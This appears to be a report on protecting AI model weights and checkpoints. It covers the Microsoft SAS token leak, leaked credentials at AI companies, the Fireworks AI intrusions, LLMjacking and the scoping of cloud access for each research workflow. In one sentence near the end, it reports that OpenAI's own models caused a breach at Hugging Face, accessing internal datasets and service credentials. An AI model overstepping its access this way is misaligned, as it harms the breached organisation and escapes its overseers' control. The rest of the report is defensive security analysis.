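If an evaluation harness loads the model itself, its identity must be able to read the checkpoint, and anyone who can change the tests can usually run code under that identity. If the harness instead queries a model server, it needs only the server's address and perhaps an API key. The server's identity reads the weights, so this arrangement can also protect them. A harness that starts its own model server on the same machine does not get this protection, because the files still have to reach that machine.

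Some tests are difficult to run through a server. Many multiple-choice benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, and services designed for chat often do not return these probabilities. Research on a model's internal calculations usually requires the weights or a specially built server. Teams that test a training run every few hours may also find it simpler to load each new checkpoint directly than to start a server for it. ByteDance's evaluation jobs routinely loaded checkpoints this way.

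Whether an evaluation harness loads model weights itself or queries a server matters more for coding benchmarks, because the harness has to run programs that the model has written. A program that runs on the harness's machine without isolation may be able to get the harness's credentials. Those credentials would give it access to the checkpoint bucket if the harness loads its own weights, but the company doesn't have to grant that access to a harness that only queries a server.

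## Shared-access tokens and Microsoft's 2023 leak

On Azure, anyone who has a SAS token, a signed web address, can read the company files it covers without an Azure account and without running code under any of the company's identities. *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how Microsoft researchers published such a token to share image-recognition models. The token also gave access to 38 TB of private data, and Microsoft did not disable it until June 2023.

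### How a SAS token works

Companies use SAS tokens because they give someone direct access to a file for a limited time, with no server in between to relay it, as Microsoft explained when it announced a newer kind of token. According to Microsoft's *Create an account SAS*, the address contains:

- the storage services and kinds of resource that it covers
- the actions that it allows, such as reading, writing, deleting or listing
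- an expiry time and, optionally, a start time
- optional limits on the network addresses and connection types that may use it
- a signature

Whoever creates the token calculates the signature from the other fields and a secret key:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(key, scope + permissions + start + expiry + other limits)

HMAC-SHA256 is a standard calculation that combines a text with a key to produce a short code, which serves as the signature. Azure Storage has the same key, so it can repeat the calculation when a request arrives and compare the results. If a user edits the expiry date in the address, the old signature no longer matches, and only someone with the key can produce a new one.

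This check normally doesn't depend on who sent the request. In the permission graph, a SAS token is a "can read" edge from anyone who has the address. If the illustrative company used Azure and one of its 84 people pasted a checkpoint address containing a SAS token into a shared document, everyone who opened the document could read the checkpoint, and no permission list would include them.

Limiting a token to certain network addresses is little help for training jobs, because Azure machines in the same region as the storage connect to it over private addresses. Microsoft warns that their requests fail if the token specifies a public address. The company running the jobs has to restrict the network itself.

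### Account, service and user delegation tokens

Azure has three kinds of SAS token, which Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* defines. They differ mainly in the key that signs them:

| | Account token | Service token | User delegation token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key | The storage account's key | The storage account's key | A temporary key that Azure issues to a person or service identity |
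| Widest scope for stored files | The whole storage account | One bucket | One bucket |
| Maximum life | None by default | None by default | Seven days |
| How to revoke it | Replace the account's key | Change its stored access policy, if it has one; otherwise replace the account's key | Revoke the temporary key, or remove the signer's storage role |
| Works after the company disables account keys | No | No | Yes |

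A stored access policy is a set of rules that Azure keeps for a bucket. According to Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy*, a company can use one to revoke a service token or change its expiry or permissions after issuing it. Account tokens do not support these policies.

Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* explains that the holder of a user delegation token gets only the permissions that both the signer and the token have. For example, if an evaluation job's identity can only read checkpoints but signs a token for reading and deleting them, the holder can only read them. The token stops working if the company removes the identity's role, although Azure's caching can delay this.

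Service identities can also sign these tokens, so someone with a short notebook session could get a week of access from another computer. Azure's built-in role for reading stored files includes the right to request the temporary signing key, but only if the company assigns the role on the storage account or at a higher level. If the company assigns it on a single container instead, the notebook can still read its checkpoints but can't sign tokens for them unless the company grants that right separately.

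Signed links on AWS and Google Cloud resemble user delegation tokens more than account tokens. Each link depends on the permissions of the identity that signed it, normally covers one action on one file, and lasts at most seven days under the current signing methods. An AWS link signed with a notebook's temporary credentials stops working sooner, when those credentials expire. Users can sign links on their own computers here too, so administrators have no complete list of them. But neither platform lets a single link give 30 years of access to everything a company stores. A researcher who wanted to share a whole bucket permanently would have to change its policy, and both platforms log that change by default.

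### Why administrators cannot list account tokens

When someone creates an account token in Azure's web portal, their browser downloads the storage account's key and signs the token on their computer. Wiz points out that Azure therefore records no event for the signing and keeps no object for the token. A service identity, by contrast, has an entry in the company's directory, with roles that a reviewer can look up.

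sjasper (2020) asked on a Microsoft forum how to list the users who had generated tokens, and a Microsoft employee replied that there was no direct way (*Reporting on SAS Token Generation*). An administrator can list the people who can get the account's key, but not the tokens they have signed with it. That list has to include people who manage storage accounts, because their roles can include the right to get the keys (Microsoft, *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account*).

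Logs can show when someone uses a token, but the company has to turn on detailed logging for each storage account and pay by the number of requests. Unused tokens do not appear in the logs. Microsoft says that Azure's monitoring service does not distinguish between the three kinds of token, so a reviewer cannot tell from a "SAS" entry alone whether it came from a seven-day token or a permanent one.

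Revoking an account token is hard for the same reason: there is no record of it to delete. The signature stays valid as long as Azure Storage accepts the key behind it, so the company has to replace the key. Microsoft's *Manage access with stored access policies* warns that this will break every application that uses the key. By default, these include the jobs in an Azure Machine Learning workspace. Every other token signed with the key also stops working, whether or not it had leaked.

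Each storage account has two keys, and replacing one does not affect tokens signed with the other. A company could reduce the disruption of replacing a key by signing outside links with one and running its jobs on the other. It would have to rely on staff to follow this practice, because anyone who can get one key can normally get both.

Closing the account of the employee who made a token does not revoke it, because the employee's account did not sign it. Deleting the files does not reliably end access either. *Delete and ReSAStore*, an analysis by the security company WithSecure, explains that an unexpired token works again if someone later creates a storage resource with the same name. A team that deletes an old checkpoint bucket and reuses its name could open the new checkpoints to people who still have the old link.

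### The token in Microsoft's repository

The repository, called `robust-models-transfer`, belonged to Microsoft's AI research division and offered code and models for image recognition. Its instructions were to download the models from an Azure address that contained an account token. The token gave full control of the whole storage account when it should have given only read access to the model files, so anyone who visited the repository could view, overwrite and delete everything in the account. The storage account was private and would still have looked private to an administrator inspecting it.

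The 38 TB of private data included backups of two employees' workstations. According to Wiz, the backups held passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | The token first appears in the public repository, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | The expiry date changes to 6 October 2051 |
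| 22 June 2023 | Wiz finds the token and reports it to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft disables the token |
| 7 July 2023 | Microsoft replaces the token in the repository |
| 16 August 2023 | Microsoft completes its investigation |
| 18 September 2023 | Both companies publish accounts of the leak |

The token's signature covers its expiry date, so nobody could have extended the old token. Someone must have signed a new one a day after the first expired, probably because the download link in the public repository had stopped working. Whoever renewed it could have noticed then that it gave access to far too much.

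Wiz could test only the second token, which was active for about 20 months. The first token probably gave equally broad access, because Wiz's timeline lists no change other than the expiry date. If so, the private data was open to anyone with the link for nearly three years. If Wiz had not reported the leak, the second token could have stayed valid for another 28 years.

An account token stops working before its expiry date only if its key changes, so Microsoft presumably replaced the key on 24 June. If so, the download would have failed for anyone who followed the repository's instructions during the next 13 days.

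### What each company says about cause and consequence

Microsoft (2023) attributes the leak to an employee who inadvertently shared an overly permissive token, and says there was "no security issue or vulnerability within Azure Storage". Wiz says the root cause was using account tokens for sharing at all. It argues that they are unsafe for outside sharing because they can last indefinitely and companies cannot properly track them.

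Both explanations are partly right. The storage service did what the token authorized, and the leak would not have happened if the researcher had selected read access to one bucket. But people usually find this kind of mistake when they review permissions, and this token had no entry to review. The design of account tokens does more to explain why the mistake lasted so long than why it happened.

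Microsoft also disclosed a failure that neither explanation covers. Its regular scan of the full history of public code repositories belonging to Microsoft and its affiliates had found the link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. A search of the place where the token leaked could therefore find it, even though a search of Azure could not. Microsoft says it has corrected the fault in its scan. It has also widened the check it supplies to GitHub. That check used to flag links to especially sensitive content, such as disk images and private keys, and now flags any token with excessive permissions or too long a lifetime.

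The companies also differ on how serious the leak was. Microsoft says it exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Wiz reports finding passwords to Microsoft services in the backups, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about internal services unless the passwords no longer worked. They may have stopped working, since Microsoft describes both workstation owners as former employees, but it does not say when they left or whether it tested the passwords.

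Each company has a financial interest in its own account, because Wiz sells software that finds overly permissive tokens and Microsoft sells the storage service. Both agree that the token covered data Microsoft meant to keep private and that outsiders used it to open that data.

### Exposure and theft

Wiz's researchers are the only outsiders known to have used the token to look at private data. Neither Microsoft nor Wiz reports that anyone else did, but they don't rule it out. TechTarget quoted Wiz's Shir Tamari as saying that practically anyone could have discovered and exploited the link, but the case is not evidence that anyone stole anything.

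Microsoft may have had no way to find out whether anyone had misused the tokens. Unless someone had turned on detailed logging for that storage account, Microsoft would have had only Azure's default metrics, which summarize requests and go back at most 93 days. The second token had been public for more than 600 days. Even detailed logs would have contained many legitimate entries, because people who downloaded the models as instructed used the same token a thief would have used. An investigator would have needed to look for requests for files other than the models.

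Neither account of the leak mentions unreleased model weights among the private data. But any checkpoint in that storage account would have been just as exposed as the backups, and 38 TB could hold 19 copies of a trillion-parameter model's weights at 2 TB each.

The public may learn less about what future leaks of this kind expose. In guidance published by Trend Micro, a security company that examined another overly permissive token, Microsoft says that using a token to access someone else's data breaks the rules of its bug bounty program, and that researchers can report a suspicious token without opening the storage. Following this guidance protects the data, but it means researchers don't see what the token exposed.

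### Write access to model files

The token's write permission put people outside Microsoft at risk. The repository had instructions for downloading a model file and loading it with a script, and Wiz reports that the file was in pickle format. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and loading a pickle file can run code contained in it. An attacker with the token could have replaced the models with versions containing malicious code, which would have run on the computer of anyone who loaded one.

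Aqua's SageMaker test used a model that its author had published with harmful code inside. With write access to Microsoft's files, an attacker could instead have put harmful code in models that people already trusted and downloaded from an address in Microsoft's own repository. If the identity that loaded one of these models could also read another company's checkpoints, Microsoft's leaked token would have given the attacker a route to that company's weights.

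Wiz says an attacker could have done this but reports no altered model. Microsoft does not discuss the possibility in its account or say whether it compared the model files with clean copies. Its assurance that customers did not need to act would be easier to rely on if it had addressed both points.

A read-only token would have removed this danger without affecting downloads, even if it had still covered the whole account. Publishing each file's checksum in the repository would also have helped, because the token gave no access to the repository. Users who checked a model against its checksum before loading it could then have detected a replacement.

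### A separate account for sharing

Wiz recommends keeping files for outsiders in a separate storage account, so that an overly broad token exposes only data the company meant to share. This is among the least disruptive remedies for research, because internal jobs keep reading their checkpoints from the same place. The company does have to store an extra copy of each published model.

A separate account also allows models that are meant to be public to be shared without tokens. Azure can allow anonymous reading of a bucket, which needs no secret and has no expiry date to extend. Anonymous reading would be dangerous in an account that also held private data, but it suits one that holds only public models.

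For sharing with a particular partner, Wiz suggests a service token tied to a stored access policy, or a user delegation token. Either would have limited the link in the 2023 leak to one bucket. User delegation tokens had existed since 2018, but the team would have had to replace the token in the repository every week, which may be why a research team would not choose this type for a public download.

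### Shorter lives for tokens

Microsoft recommends that every SAS token expire within an hour and that programs request a new one whenever they need it. The token in the repository was set to last 30 years.

An hour is plenty for a small file but short for a large model. Transferring the 2 TB of weights of a trillion-parameter model in one hour requires a steady 556 MB per second. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, or 125 MB per second, the transfer takes:

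2,000,000 MB ÷ 125 MB per second = 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

A full training checkpoint of 12 to 14 TB would take 27 to 31 hours. The partner's software would need at least 5 one-hour tokens in a row for the weights, and up to 32 for the checkpoint. Switching tokens is simple to automate, but a script written for one permanent address will fail partway through. A token that lasts a day or two is a reasonable compromise for a single transfer if it covers only the files involved.

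Azure now lets a company set an upper limit on the life of tokens for a storage account. According to Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures*, the limit has two modes:

- **Log**, the default, allows a request made with an over-long token and records the violation if the company has turned on logging.
- **Block** refuses the request.

Administrators cannot list tokens, but Block mode largely removes the need to, because Azure Storage checks a token's validity period when someone uses it. With a seven-day limit in Block mode, Azure would have refused the 2051 token on its first use, while in Log mode the token would have kept working.

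The limit has some drawbacks. Block mode does not apply to service tokens with a stored access policy. On some accounts, the company has to replace both keys before it can set a limit. Replacing them interrupts programs that use them, but it also ends every existing account token. A limit below three days stops Azure File Sync, a service that copies files between offices and the cloud, from renewing its token.

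### Disabling account keys

The most thorough remedy is to disable key-based authorization on the storage account. Azure then rejects all account and service tokens, even newly signed ones, but still accepts user delegation tokens. As of December 2025, key-based authorization was enabled by default, though Microsoft recommends disabling it.

Disabling key access causes little disruption for a new project, and Microsoft offers the option when a customer creates an Azure Machine Learning workspace. On an existing account, it breaks any program that still relies on a key. Microsoft warns that several Azure services still rely on keys, and that people who use Azure's browser-based command window would lose access to files they had saved in the affected account. It advises customers to study their logs and move each program to identity-based access before disabling keys.

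The logs may make that study harder because they count requests made with user delegation tokens together with requests made with account tokens, and disabling keys would break only the account token requests. A team that sees thousands of token requests from its evaluation jobs may wrongly conclude that disabling keys is too risky.

Someone could also turn the keys back on later to fix a failing job. A company can apply a built-in Azure rule across many storage accounts to stop even authorized users from doing so.

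### Narrower tokens in 2026

Disabling keys is easier when user delegation tokens can serve the same purpose. Microsoft has extended these tokens to Azure's file shares, which is useful to teams that keep checkpoints there instead of in buckets.

*Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available* (despindola, 2026) announced in April 2026 that a token could cover one folder within a bucket. Previously, a token covered either a single file or the whole bucket, except in storage accounts set up with true folders. Large checkpoints often consist of many files, so a team sharing one training run had to sign a token for each file or expose every other run in the bucket. The team can now sign one token for that run's folder.

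*Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity* (ellievail, 2026) describes another change, introduced as a preview in February, that ties a token to one named identity. The recipient has to sign in as that identity through Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service, before the address works, so a stranger who finds it in a public repository cannot use it. The recipient can belong to another organization if the storage account's settings allow it. This would suit a company that sends a checkpoint to an outside evaluator, but the sender has to know the recipient's identity in advance, so it doesn't work for models that anyone may download.

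## Leaked credentials and intrusions at AI companies

Many AI companies have published credentials along with their code, as Microsoft's researchers did. In 2025, Wiz scanned the public code of leading private AI companies and found leaked credentials at 65 percent of them. At one company, a leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models. Attackers have also broken into AI companies with stolen credentials. In October 2026, intruders at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for other businesses, accessed incomplete model weights belonging to some of its customers.

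### Scans of public code

Programmers sometimes accidentally leave credentials in code they publish on GitHub, a code-sharing site where anyone can search it. For *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*, a study for the security company Lasso, Lanyado (2023) searched GitHub and Hugging Face for tokens that let a program read or change files on Hugging Face. Wiz's *Exposure Report* covers a short list of companies but many more kinds of credential.

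| | Lanyado, 2023 | Wiz, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | Hugging Face tokens in public files on GitHub and Hugging Face | Private companies on the Forbes AI 50 list, minus a few with no GitHub presence |
| Test of validity | Submitted each token to a Hugging Face service that returns its owner and permissions | Calls the leaks "verified" but does not explain how |
| Result | 1,681 valid tokens, with access to 723 organizations' accounts | Leaks at 65 percent of companies |
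| Private models within reach | More than 10,000 | About 1,000, through one token |

Lanyado listed the models that each token's owner could open, so the figure of 10,000 counts models that a thief could have copied. The study reports no thefts. As a test, Lanyado downloaded one private Microsoft model with a type of token that Hugging Face had announced it was retiring. These tokens could no longer change files, but they could still read them until Lanyado reported the problem and Hugging Face fixed it. A company that retires an old type of credential therefore needs to check that it has ended read access as well as write access.

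Wiz does not say how many companies it left out, but it must have scanned fewer than 50, since 65 percent of 50 is 32.5. If it scanned 40 to 49 companies, 26 to 32 of them had a leak.

Most of those leaks probably did not expose weights. Of the two companies Wiz names, LangChain leaked keys that gave access to its monitoring platform and a list of its staff, and ElevenLabs leaked a key for its own commercial service. Wiz describes only one company, unnamed, whose private models were accessible. Employees of that company had also leaked Weights & Biases keys that exposed training data for many private models. The 65 percent figure is a fair warning about how AI companies handle credentials, but it is a poor measure of how many exposed a model.

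Wiz also searched more widely than an ordinary scan, including old versions of files, deleted copies of repositories, automated build logs and employees' personal accounts. The token that gave access to the 1,000 models was in a deleted copy of a repository, so its owner may well have assumed it was gone. Wiz found a leak at a company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub, but found none at another with 60 public repositories and 28 members.

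Lasso and Wiz both sell security products, and Wiz began with the hypothesis that any AI company with enough code on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets". Wiz openly reported that its results did not fully support this, which is some reason to trust its count. The two studies cannot show whether the problem is growing, because Lanyado counted tokens from all kinds of users and Wiz counted companies.

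Leaked credentials can keep working long after someone finds them. Meta, Google and Microsoft were among the organizations that revoked their tokens on the day Lanyado warned them, but almost half of Wiz's warnings either failed to reach the company or received no response.

A token's permissions determine how much damage a leak can do. In 2024, Hugging Face found that an intruder might have accessed secrets stored in Spaces, its demo-hosting service. According to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*, the company then removed organization tokens from Spaces and planned to replace its general read and write tokens with fine-grained ones, which a user can restrict to named repositories. A program that evaluates one private model can then use a token that opens only that model's repository.

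Scans of public code also miss weaknesses inside the platforms that store models. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how Wiz's researchers uploaded models containing their own code to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They got past the barriers between customers on all three platforms and reached other customers' private models and data. A company with no credentials leaked on GitHub could still have had its models exposed this way. The three providers have since fixed the flaws.

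### Two intrusions at Fireworks AI

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the two bulletins the company published. According to the first, the intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs in a limited number of customers' accounts. These settings included keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. At that point, Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

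Fireworks published its second bulletin on 9 November, after an investigation with Unit 42. The company said that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Its earlier statement of "no evidence" may have been accurate at the time, but a customer who took it to mean that its models were safe would have been wrong for a month.

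It is unclear what "incomplete" means here. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, quotes the phrase "incomplete models". *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, translates it as unfinished weights. If some of the files were missing, the model might not run. If the files were checkpoints from unfinished training runs, a thief could have a working model, and one saved late in a run might be nearly as good as the final version. None of these accounts gives the number of models involved or establishes that the intruder copied them.

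As in the ShadowRay attacks, though, a real intruder reached private models, this time with a company's own credentials.

In the second intrusion, on 24 October, an intruder reached Fireworks' research and development machines through the outside cloud provider that hosted them, and ran a program that exposed more customer data. Bloomberg's source said tens of thousands of files were involved, some of which contained customer data. Development machines are likely to have broad permissions because engineers use them to try things out, and these could evidently reach customer data.

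杨 reports that Fireworks responded by replacing credentials and service accounts and removing excess permissions. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves for batch jobs and some kinds of training, and moved other training jobs to a more isolated environment. Fireworks could have removed the excess permissions before the intrusion with little disruption. Blocking uploads and downloads interrupted customers' work, and a company is more likely to need such broad measures when it does not yet know which identities an intruder controls.

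### What Fireworks' credentials opened at its customers

Fireworks also held credentials for its customers' own systems, and three well-known customers have traced incidents to it.

| Customer | What Fireworks held | What the attacker reached |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Credentials for a cloud environment that Uber had built for it | Driver's license data |
| Cursor, which makes a code editor | A key to a read-only bucket | Records of coding sessions, some containing credentials |
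| Notion, which makes workplace software | Chat transcripts | Transcripts from fewer than 1 percent of workspaces |

David points out that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three. The Notion figure comes from Arghire (2026), *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

Cursor had followed the usual advice and given its vendor read access to only one storage bucket. According to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*, credentials in the bucket's files then gave an attacker access to other business software that Cursor used. The attacker later used a stolen internal credential to place a tampered programming tool in Cursor's marketplace, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

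The key had only a "can read" edge to the bucket in a permission graph, so the route should have ended there. The route continued because the files contained credentials for other identities. Weights do not normally contain passwords, but the logs and settings that training jobs save beside them might. Giving an outside evaluator access to only the checkpoint files, rather than the training run's whole folder, would reduce this risk with little effect on the evaluator's work.

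Uber's alerts did not go off when the attacker read its data. The attacker used a valid credential that Uber had issued for this kind of access, which makes such reads hard to tell from ordinary ones. Uber learned of the problem from its vendor on 9 October, two days after the attacker used the credentials, and cut the connection the same day.

Notion waited longer to hear from Fireworks, which first notified it on 2 November and told it four days later that attackers might have accessed customer data, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The attacker may not have reached Notion's data until the second intrusion, which was still nine days before the first notice. A company that stores its checkpoints with a vendor has to rely on the vendor to notice and report an intrusion.

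### Thieves who want to use a model

Fireworks linked its October intrusions to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, a trade known as LLMjacking. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, describes how thieves send requests to a model at the victim's expense and resell the service to their own customers, which doesn't require copying the weights.

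The attackers most often got in with stolen cloud credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, which reports Google's findings. These included service account keys, long-lived credentials for service identities on Google Cloud. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 used a misconfigured service account key to get into a cloud machine, then used that access to reach an AI model service.

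In several cases, attackers used stolen keys to turn on AI services that the victim had switched off. The victims were not using the permission to enable these services and could probably have removed it without affecting any work. Fraudulent charges built up within hours, exceeding $100,000 in a day for some victims and reaching $1 million in total for a few organizations.

One resale service, Jet Night, offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, compared with $100 to $250 for a similar legitimate subscription. An attacker who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. To earn money from such customers, a thief with stolen weights would first have to store them, find suitable hardware and run a service, none of which is necessary with a stolen key.

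Such thieves might still take weights if they found them. Mandiant's cases were in finance, retail, technology and transportation, where many companies rent models from a provider and have no valuable weights of their own. In one intrusion, the attacker also searched databases for passwords and carried out storage operations that investigators linked to data theft. If the same service identity can call a model and read a checkpoint bucket, anyone who steals its key can do both. Separate identities would prevent a thief from using a key stolen for model access to copy the weights.

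### A stolen key at METR

On 31 August, METR, a nonprofit that tests the abilities of AI models, published an account of how one of its keys was stolen (METR, 2026). In March, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine that held a METR key for publicly available models. A fault in the researcher's app disabled its login without warning, which left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker took the key and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 of credits that the models' developer had given METR for free.

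METR gives several reasons for missing the theft. Its evaluations regularly use a lot of compute, and its staff were used to strange errors from unreleased models. It had no bill to pay and could not set a spending limit on the key. Large reads from a checkpoint bucket are just as easy to overlook.

The harm was limited because METR keeps keys for public models separate from keys for unreleased models or models without their usual safeguards, and the researcher had no access to the second group. An attacker could therefore use the stolen key to waste money, but not to access anything confidential.

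Such a division failed in METR's second incident. In May, while attackers were probing its public systems, METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching a database of test results. The database was supposed to contain only results from less sensitive models, but someone had included some sensitive results by mistake. An outside researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR investigated with help from its security consultants and found no indication that the attackers had discovered it. Someone could make the same mistake by copying a sensitive checkpoint to a bucket meant for public models.

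According to SecurityWeek, Braintrust, an evaluation platform that stores customers' keys for AI providers, disclosed a breach in 2026 that affected at least one customer, and three more reported suspicious jumps in usage. Techzine, citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private online forum got access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, through an outside vendor and used the model, but does not report that they stole its weights.

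According to OpenAI (2026), its own models were responsible for a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, in which they accessed some internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

### Why a theft of weights could stay hidden

Public reports probably overstate how much more often thieves take model use than weights, because stolen use eventually produces a bill. Copying weights costs the victim very little. At an illustrative price of 9 cents per gigabyte for data leaving a cloud platform, a thief who copied 2 TB of weights would add this much to the victim's bill:

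2,000 GB × $0.09 = $180

METR took weeks to notice $600,000 of stolen usage. A company that trains large models would be unlikely to notice a $180 charge for the copying, and without read logs, that charge might be its only record of it.

A company that notices a breach can largely choose what to publish about it. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general because the stolen data included driver's license details. State breach laws like these protect personal information, so they would not usually require a notice about stolen model weights, although other rules or contracts might. The company whose token gave access to 1,000 private models did not let Wiz name it. METR published its account voluntarily, but it first showed the text to several AI companies and changed some wording after their comments.

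The lack of a confirmed theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that there were five thefts of weights and that each had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, independently of the others. The chance that the public would hear of none of them is:

0.9^5 = 59 percent

Nobody knows how likely a theft is to be disclosed. If the chance were 50 percent, five thefts would all stay hidden only about 3 percent of the time, so the lack of public reports would be much more reassuring.

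## How narrowly each research workflow can be scoped

A training job usually needs to read only its own run's checkpoints and perhaps one base model, so a company can remove its access to everything else in the bucket without stopping the work. Access for evaluation jobs and model servers can be almost as narrow. Notebooks are harder to restrict because researchers often don't know in advance which checkpoint they will want to examine. Removing too much access breaks any workflow, and the problem may not show up until a machine crashes or the company has to withdraw a faulty release.

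### From 2,000 files to 41

Suppose a bucket holds 50 training runs, each with 40 single-file checkpoints. The last checkpoint of one run is the base model that the other 49 runs fine-tune.

- An identity that can read the whole bucket reaches 50 × 40 = 2,000 files.
- A fine-tuning job that can read only its own run and the base model reaches 40 + 1 = 41 files.

The limit prevents the job from reading 1,959 of the files, or 98 percent. A malicious package running inside the job could not read them either, unless the job's identity could run code as another identity.

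The company sets this limit by folder. Most object storage has no true folders, but a policy can allow a job to read only files whose names begin with certain text, such as the name of a run. Listing files requires a separate permission. AWS's narrower sample policies restrict reading to named files but allow listing the whole input bucket, so a job could still see the names of every other run's checkpoints unless the company added a further condition.

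### Giving each run different access

Folder limits do little if all 50 runs share an identity, because that identity needs access to all 50 folders. The most direct solution is one identity per run. The company can then use its logs to see which run read a file, and can disable the identity when the run ends. Google Cloud advises disabling an unused identity for a while before deleting it, because a new identity with the same name does not inherit the old one's permissions.

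Giving each job its own identity can exceed the limit on the number of identities. A lab that created an AWS role for each of 300 jobs a day would reach the default limit of 1,000 roles on the fourth day and the maximum of 10,000 on the 34th, so it would need software to remove old roles.

A company can instead keep one broad role and issue a narrower credential for each job. On AWS, a program that requests a temporary credential can attach a session policy, a list of permissions for that credential alone. The credential then allows only what both the role and the session policy allow. AWS's *Session policies for Amazon EKS Pod Identity* describes this method for jobs on its managed Kubernetes service. Each job still needs its own Kubernetes service account, but all the jobs can share an AWS role. After an administrator tightens a session policy, the service may issue credentials with the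 old permissions for up to 10 seconds. A running job can also keep using its existing credential until it expires.

Google Cloud recommends a token broker for programs that start jobs with different needs. The broker is a separate program whose identity can request short-lived tokens for several narrower identities, and it gives each job only the token that job needs. Google Cloud also lets a program narrow a token to particular resources before passing it on. The broker can reach all 2,000 files in the example, so the company has to keep researchers' code off the broker's machine.

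A single policy can cover every run by allowing a job to read a file if a label on the job's credential matches a label on the file. AWS's managed Kubernetes service automatically labels credentials with details that include the names of the cluster, namespace, service account and pod (the unit in which Kubernetes runs a program). Customers cannot add their own labels at that step, but they can label the role.

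Anyone who can set a label can change the access that depends on it. People who start a pod can usually choose its name, so a policy that matched files to pod names would let them choose which files to read. Matching on the service account is safer if the company restricts who can use each account. The training job also has to label every checkpoint it saves, or the run won't be able to read its own files after a crash.

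### Limits set by the platforms

AWS has recently made separate roles more practical. It raised the maximum number of roles per account from 5,000 to 10,000 in May (AWS, 2026) and the default limit on managed policies per role from 10 to 20 in August (AWS, 2026). The table gives the main limits in current documentation.

| Limit | Value | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| AWS roles per account | 1,000 by default, 10,000 at most | One role per run |
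| Managed policies per role | 20 by default, 25 at most | Combining permissions for several tasks |
| Size of a customer's managed policy | 6,144 characters | Long lists of folders |
| Policies written directly into a role | 10,240 characters in total | Long lists of folders |
| Session policy | 2,048 characters | Folders named in one job's credential |
| Labels passed with a credential request | 50 | Matching jobs to data |
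| Life of a requested AWS credential | 15 minutes to 12 hours; 1 hour by default | Long jobs |
| AWS credential requests | 600 per second per account and region by default | Large groups of jobs starting together |
| Kubernetes identity links on AWS | 5,000 per cluster | One service account per run |
| Google custom accounts | 20 per project, region and service | One account per run |

The size of a session policy matters most for jobs that read from many runs. Suppose each folder's name takes 50 characters and the rest of the policy takes 200:

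(2,048 − 200) ÷ 50 = 36 folders, rounded down

A job that compared all 50 runs could not list every folder in one session policy. A policy attached to the role could hold the list, since its 6,144-character limit allows 118 folders by the same calculation. Labels would remove the need for a list, but AWS does not let customers combine its automatic labels with session policies on this service, because the two together can exceed another size limit.

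The 12-hour maximum does not prevent long training runs, because software can request new credentials as old ones expire. A three-week run would need at least 42 sets. Expiry therefore ends a job's access only if the broker stops issuing credentials when the job finishes. According to AWS, a role's maximum session length does not apply when an AWS service assumes the role, so lowering that setting would not shorten a SageMaker job's access.

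### The least access for each workflow

| Workflow | Least access to checkpoints | Control | What fails if the company cuts further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook | Read one checkpoint while a researcher studies it | Credential for one file and one session | Direct study of the weights |
| Training | Write to the run's folder | Folder limit without read permission | Saving progress |
| Resumption | Read the run's folder | Identity that belongs to the run | Recovery from a crash |
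| Fine-tuning | Read one base model; write to the run's folder | Read limit on one file | Loading the base model |
| Sweep | Read one base model; use the sweep's folder | One identity for the sweep | Trials that reuse each other's weights |
| Tracking | None | Stored file addresses | Nothing further to cut |
| Evaluation | Read the checkpoints under test | Credential for those files | Comparisons with older models |
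| Deployment | Read the current release | Separate release account | Restarts and added servers |
| Rollback | Read earlier releases | Standing access to a few past versions | Withdrawal of a faulty release |

### Notebooks

A notebook can start training jobs without being able to read checkpoints itself if the company gives the jobs a separate role and limits which roles the notebook can pass to them. The company also has to control what code those jobs run, or a researcher can submit a job that copies the checkpoints to a bucket the notebook can read.

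AWS's historical guide to permissions includes a rule that lets a person open a notebook only if its "owner" label matches that person's identity. This keeps a researcher from opening a colleague's notebook to gain wider access. The rule would also block shared notebooks, so a team that worked in them would need a label for the group.

Many notebook users look only at measurements or a model's answers and don't need the weight files, but researchers who study a model's internal calculations often do. The company could give these researchers a credential that covers one checkpoint and lasts a working day, with a quick way to request another. Without that access, they would have to submit each step as a separate job, which would be a serious burden when each result determines what to examine next.

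### Training and recovery from a crash

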